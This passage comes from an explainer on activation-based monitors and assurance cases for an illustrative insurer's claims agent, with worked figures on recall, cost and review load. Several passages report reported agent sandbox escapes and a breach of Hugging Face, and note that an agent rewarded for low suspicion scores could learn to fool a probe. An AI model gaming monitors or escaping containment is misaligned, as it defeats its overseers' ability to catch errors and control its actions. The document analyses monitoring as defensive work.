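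However, the people who labelled these chains had no access to the model's actual reasons and judged by visible signs, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. A refusal letter that cites the plumber's report but is actually based on two earlier claims has no such sign, so good agreement with these labels doesn't show that CIE-Scorer would catch such a letter.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied a task closer to claims work, in which a model answers questions using documents found by a search. They compared the attribution graphs of right and wrong answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The graphs of right answers tended to have longer paths and more connections, while a few nodes dominated the graphs of wrong answers. On questions with a mix of useful and distracting passages, wrong answers relied more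 on text that matched the question superficially. An insurance agent might make this kind of error if it relied on a paragraph about burst pipes in a report that goes on to describe a slow leak.

A detector trained on these graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right, which is a weak baseline because models are poor judges of their own work. Half of the test answers were wrong, so the result can't be used to estimate the review workload for a system that is usually right.

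Guo and colleagues also tested a repair on many more cases than the CRV study did. They strengthened the model's attention to the question and weakened its early attention to the retrieved passages. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. That is a net gain of about 34 correct answers, so the change may also have made some correct answers wrong. They applied it to every question, so it didn't depend on the detector finding the errors first.

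Other researchers analyse attention alone, without transcoders, which takes much less computation. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, look for bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens and need only one run of the model. On two benchmarks, they report consistent improvements over earlier attention-based methods and over methods that compare several answers. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) needs no training beyond a single threshold and reports 85.9% to 95.6% accuracy at recognising valid mathematical reasoning across seven models, but leaves reasoning in ordinary language to future work. These methods could be more practical for flagging suspicious outputs, but they don't identify a feature that an investigator could switch off to test what caused an error.

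## Using internal monitoring in an assurance process

A monitor that reads activations can flag decisions that look suspicious, but the illustrative insurer can't use it alone to determine whether its agent may decide claims unattended. Its managers also need an argument that connects the results of the monitor and every other check to the number of wrong decisions that reach customers. An assurance case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

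Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when the main concern is physical harm. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other fields, including the car industry and healthcare, have since adopted them. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

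The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for advanced AI that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. The insurer would make the same mistake if it cited the supplier's benchmark score as evidence that its agent was reliable without explaining why the benchmark's tasks resemble household insurance claims.

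### A short case for the claims agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. The insurer could not defend an unconditional claim, because its tests cover only some kinds of household claim and one version of the agent. Suppose its managers choose this one, with illustrative figures:

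*No more than 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong when they reach customers, as long as the claims are for household damage under $5,000, the mix of claims stays within the range tested, and nobody has changed the agent or its checks since the last test.*

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent gets no more than 5% of current claims wrong | A random sample of recent claims that experienced handlers decided without seeing the agent's answers |
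| The first verifier flags 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones | The verifier's results on the same sample |
| The internal monitor flags enough of the wrong decisions that the verifier accepts | A test on accepted decisions only |
| Handlers correct 90% of the wrong decisions they review and leave the correct ones alone | Past claims with known answers, mixed into the handlers' queue |
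| The insurer will notice if any of this changes | Logs, regular samples and a new test after every update |

Together, these claims determine whether the main one holds. Of 500 wrong decisions a month, the first verifier flags 400 and accepts 100. Handlers correct 360 of the flagged ones and miss 40. That leaves 140 wrong decisions, or 1.4%, that reach customers, so the case fails without an internal monitor. To reduce the total to 100, the monitor would have to flag at least 45 of the 100 errors that the verifier accepted, since handlers would again miss a tenth of those flagged.

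The insurer would need a separate branch for its limit of five wrongful refusals a month. Someone also has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner.

### What a monitor adds to the checks before it

Suppose the internal monitor has 50% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Its effect depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first verifier:

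| Each month (illustrative) | No monitor | Misses are independent | Monitor misses the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that no check flags | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Flagged errors that handlers miss | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions that reach customers | 140 | 95 | 140 |
| Extra false alarms | 0 | About 430 | About 430 |

The insurer needs to know the monitor's added recall, which is the share of errors the monitor flags among those the earlier checks accepted. Its recall on all errors can be the same in both of the last two columns. A monitor with 50% recall flags 250 of the 500 wrong decisions. Those 250 could all be among the 400 that the verifier had already flagged, or they could include all 100 that the verifier missed.

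Measuring added recall takes a lot of work because accepted errors are rare. With one error in about 87 accepted claims, handlers would have to decide about 4,300 accepted claims again to find 50 errors. If the monitor had flagged 25 of those errors, the insurer could be 95% confident only that the true added recall was above about 38%, which is less than the 45% its case requires. A monitor that flagged 35 would raise that lower bound to about 58%, which would be enough. An insurer that chooses a monitor only slightly better than required may therefore never gather enough evidence to prove that it is good enough.

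Reviewing only the monitor's alarms would take less work, but it would not reveal the errors the monitor missed. OpenAI addresses this problem in its own monitoring by sending the next stage of review a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For the insurer, 5% of the claims that pass both checks would be about 410 a month. That sample would contain two or three errors if the monitor's misses were independent and about five if the monitor added nothing. Chance could easily produce such a difference in one month, but over six months the totals would be about 15 and 30.

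A monitor that reads activations may add more recall when an agent leaves out its real reason than when it is confidently wrong. For example, if the agent uses the customer's two earlier claims but cites only the plumber's report, a verifier that reads the letter would find nothing wrong, but the activations might contain traces of the real reason. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, found that they beat every text monitor that read only an agent's actions, but it also notes that such probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. Honest mistakes are probably more common than deception in claims work, so these results don't apply to it directly.

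The monitor's value also depends on what reviews cost. At the illustrative $18 per review, its 478 alarms would cost about $8,600 a month and lead to 45 corrections, at about $190 each. That is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs $400. If the monitor caught only ten of the missed errors, each correction would cost about $875.

### Access to the activations

An insurer that wants an internal monitor can either run an open-weights model itself or use a closed model and have the provider run the monitor and report the results.

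An open model gives the insurer full access and a version that nobody else can change, but it may make more mistakes. Suppose the insurer switched to an open model so that it could add the monitor, the checks and handlers performed as before, and misses were independent. If the open model got 7.4% of claims wrong instead of 5%, about 140 wrong decisions would reach customers each month, the same as with the closed model and no monitor.

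With a closed model, the insurer would depend on its contract with the provider. The provider would have to run a monitor trained on the insurer's labelled claims and return a score for each decision, along with the monitor's version. The contract should require notice of changes to the monitor as well as to the model. The insurer would have to send customers' files to the provider to train the monitor, and would need a lawful basis for doing so.

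Large developers already use internal monitors, but the ones they have described serve the developers' own safety purposes. Google's probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring for unauthorised actions by agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company monitors its frontier models in most external deployments as well as internal ones. An agent that mistakes a sudden leak for a gradual one hasn't attacked anything or exceeded its permissions, so its mistake is outside what these monitors are meant to detect.

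Business customers can buy checks that work on text, such as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, and can put any verifier they like around a closed model. An insurer that also wants a probe to detect wrong decisions has to ask the provider whether it would train and run one, because a provider that uses probes internally may not offer them to customers.

### What a provider's safety case covers

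The insurer might hope to rely on a safety case written by its provider. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

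According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include live monitoring with high recall and alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. They cover only reinforcement learning training, not use of the finished model. OpenAI has since put part of the idea into practice. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which an agent generates output must now be linked to an approved safety case.

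These documents address a different question from the insurer's. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, leaves out businesses that build products on another company's model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks. The insurer could cite a provider's safety case as evidence that the agent is unlikely to try to get round a payment limit, but not as evidence that it rarely refuses valid claims.

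### Turning a score into a working control

Someone who didn't build the monitor should validate it on the insurer's own claims. The OCC guidance for US banks also covers validating suppliers' products, although it excludes generative AI. The validator should report how much recall the monitor adds for water, storm and theft claims separately, and compare the monitor with a text-only checker trained on the same labels. If the text-only checker adds as much recall, the insurer may not need access to activations.

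The threshold has to fit the number of claims that handlers can review. In the illustrative case, they can review 2,000 a month, and the first verifier already sends them 1,350, which leaves room for 650 alarms from the monitor. If 50 of those are real errors, 600 can be false alarms, which allows a false alarm rate of 7%. In a stormy month with 15,000 claims, the two checks would send handlers about 2,740 claims at the original rates. The insurer should decide in advance whether it would then bring in more handlers or make customers wait. Raising the threshold would lower recall, and the insurer would have to recalculate its case.

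Each alarm also needs a defined response. The insurer could hold the payment or refusal after an alarm until a handler has reviewed the file. It must also decide what happens if the monitor stops working. OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room, denies all requests for model output if it becomes unavailable, according to Raj. If the insurer copied this rule, it would send about 330 claims to its handlers for each day the monitor was down, and some households would wait longer for money they needed.

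Logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. The insurer would store the versions of both checks, their scores and thresholds, and the handler's decision, along with the records it needs to rerun a claim. It could also keep the activations that the probe read, so that engineers could test a new probe on old decisions. The activations for each claim are a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 8 kilobytes, so storing one list per claim would fill only about 80 megabytes a month.

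If the insurer rewarded its agent for low suspicion scores, the agent might learn to produce activations that the probe scores as safe while making the same errors. Training an agent on its chain of thought carries the same risk, and OpenAI advises in its guidelines hiding the chain of thought from automated graders.

Every change of model requires a new test of the probe. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and after retraining, the same position in the activation vector may carry different information. The old probe would still produce scores, but they might be meaningless. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also recommends retesting agents at regular intervals, because newer models are not always more reliable.

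Testing an updated agent only on old errors could miss new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The insurer could do the same on a smaller scale by adding every confirmed error to its test set and recording which checks missed it.

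### Four uses and the evidence for each

An insurer could use an internal monitor to debug the agent, choose claims for review, block actions or support certification. The evidence it needs grows with the harm that a faulty monitor could do:

| Use | Evidence needed | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging during development | Ordinary tests improve after developers fix what the monitor pointed to | In a few cases, mostly in small open models |
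| Sorting cases for review | The monitor adds recall on the firm's own cases and beats cheaper checks | For other tasks, such as mathematics and factual questions, often with a small lead over text-based checks |
| Blocking an action | The false alarm rate is low enough on live cases, and the firm has tested how it stops and releases actions | For misuse and unauthorised actions, but not for wrong decisions on claims |
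| Evidence for certification | Outsiders accept the metric, the threshold and the test, and the results still hold after updates | No |

Debugging needs the least evidence because developers can check every lead. For example, if the probe's scores rise whenever a file contains earlier claims, developers could remove those claims from the files the agent reads and rerun the usual tests. If accuracy doesn't improve, they have lost some time, but no customers have been harmed.

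Before using the monitor to sort claims, the insurer could run it for several months without acting on its scores, then compare the claims it would have flagged with the results of random reviews. This would show whether the monitor improves recall before handlers spend time on its alarms.

Blocking is riskier, since a false alarm delays or stops something that should have happened. At the illustrative rates, about nine in ten of the decisions the monitor flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag only holds a decision until a handler reads the file, but the insurer should not let the monitor refuse payments by itself.

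OpenAI has reported some successes in detecting unauthorised actions. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, a restricted test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

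These two incidents are weak evidence of how well internal monitors work. OpenAI already knew about the first one when it tested the system, and two successes aren't enough to estimate recall or a false alarm rate. Other parts of the system may also have been responsible for the detections. The probes are followed by a model that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, an agent that investigates alerts, and further automated and human stages. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes because of the probes' sensitivity and go straight to the reviewing model. The September alert came during training, so it may not have involved activations.

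The full system also costs far more to run than a probe. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Most of that overhead probably comes from the later stages, since Kramár and colleagues found probes to be thousands of times cheaper than a language model doing the same check. An insurer that budgets for a probe should include the cost of checking the probe's alarms.

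Certification would require the most evidence, and no monitor has met that standard. Aircraft systems must meet reliability targets based on the consequences of failure before they enter service, and the Princeton researchers suggest a similar approach for agents. Feakins and colleagues note that advanced AI has no equivalent of the industry standards from which carmakers and others derive their safety requirements. An assessor would therefore have no agreed level of added recall to compare with the insurer's monitor results. *Telling FIBS* recommends probes for monitoring but warns that false alarms may cause problems in realistic use. It also concludes that researchers need to understand models' personas better before using probes for ambitious pre-deployment audits.

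Developers themselves may push for ways to measure monitoring. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on capability, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common measures of monitoring could eventually help buyers compare models. But the proposal concerns control over very capable systems, and a model that passed such a monitoring test could still get 5% of household claims wrong.

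### Confirmation bias

Critics object that an assurance case encourages its writers to look for evidence that they are right. A team whose job is to argue that the agent is acceptable may report the monitor's good results on water damage and leave out the poor ones on storms. Feakins and colleagues call cases "paper safety" when they become bureaucratic exercises that merely confirm a decision already made. They cite the official review of the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 argument that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

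Feakins and colleagues accept that this criticism applies to many safety cases for advanced AI, which developers write after the system is finished and base on tests that found nothing wrong. They propose starting the case during design, by listing what could go wrong, and adding evidence until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers reduced the risks at every stage of design, not just because test flights ended without a crash.

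Starting earlier would make it harder to leave out an inconvenient hazard, but the team would still want its system approved. The insurer could assign someone outside the team to find evidence against the case, and decide in advance which result would defeat it. For example, it could agree to stop unattended decisions if the random samples of claims that passed both checks contained more than 22 errors in six months. With the illustrative figures, the error count would exceed that limit by chance about 3% of the time if the monitor's misses were independent, and about 92% of the time if the monitor added nothing.
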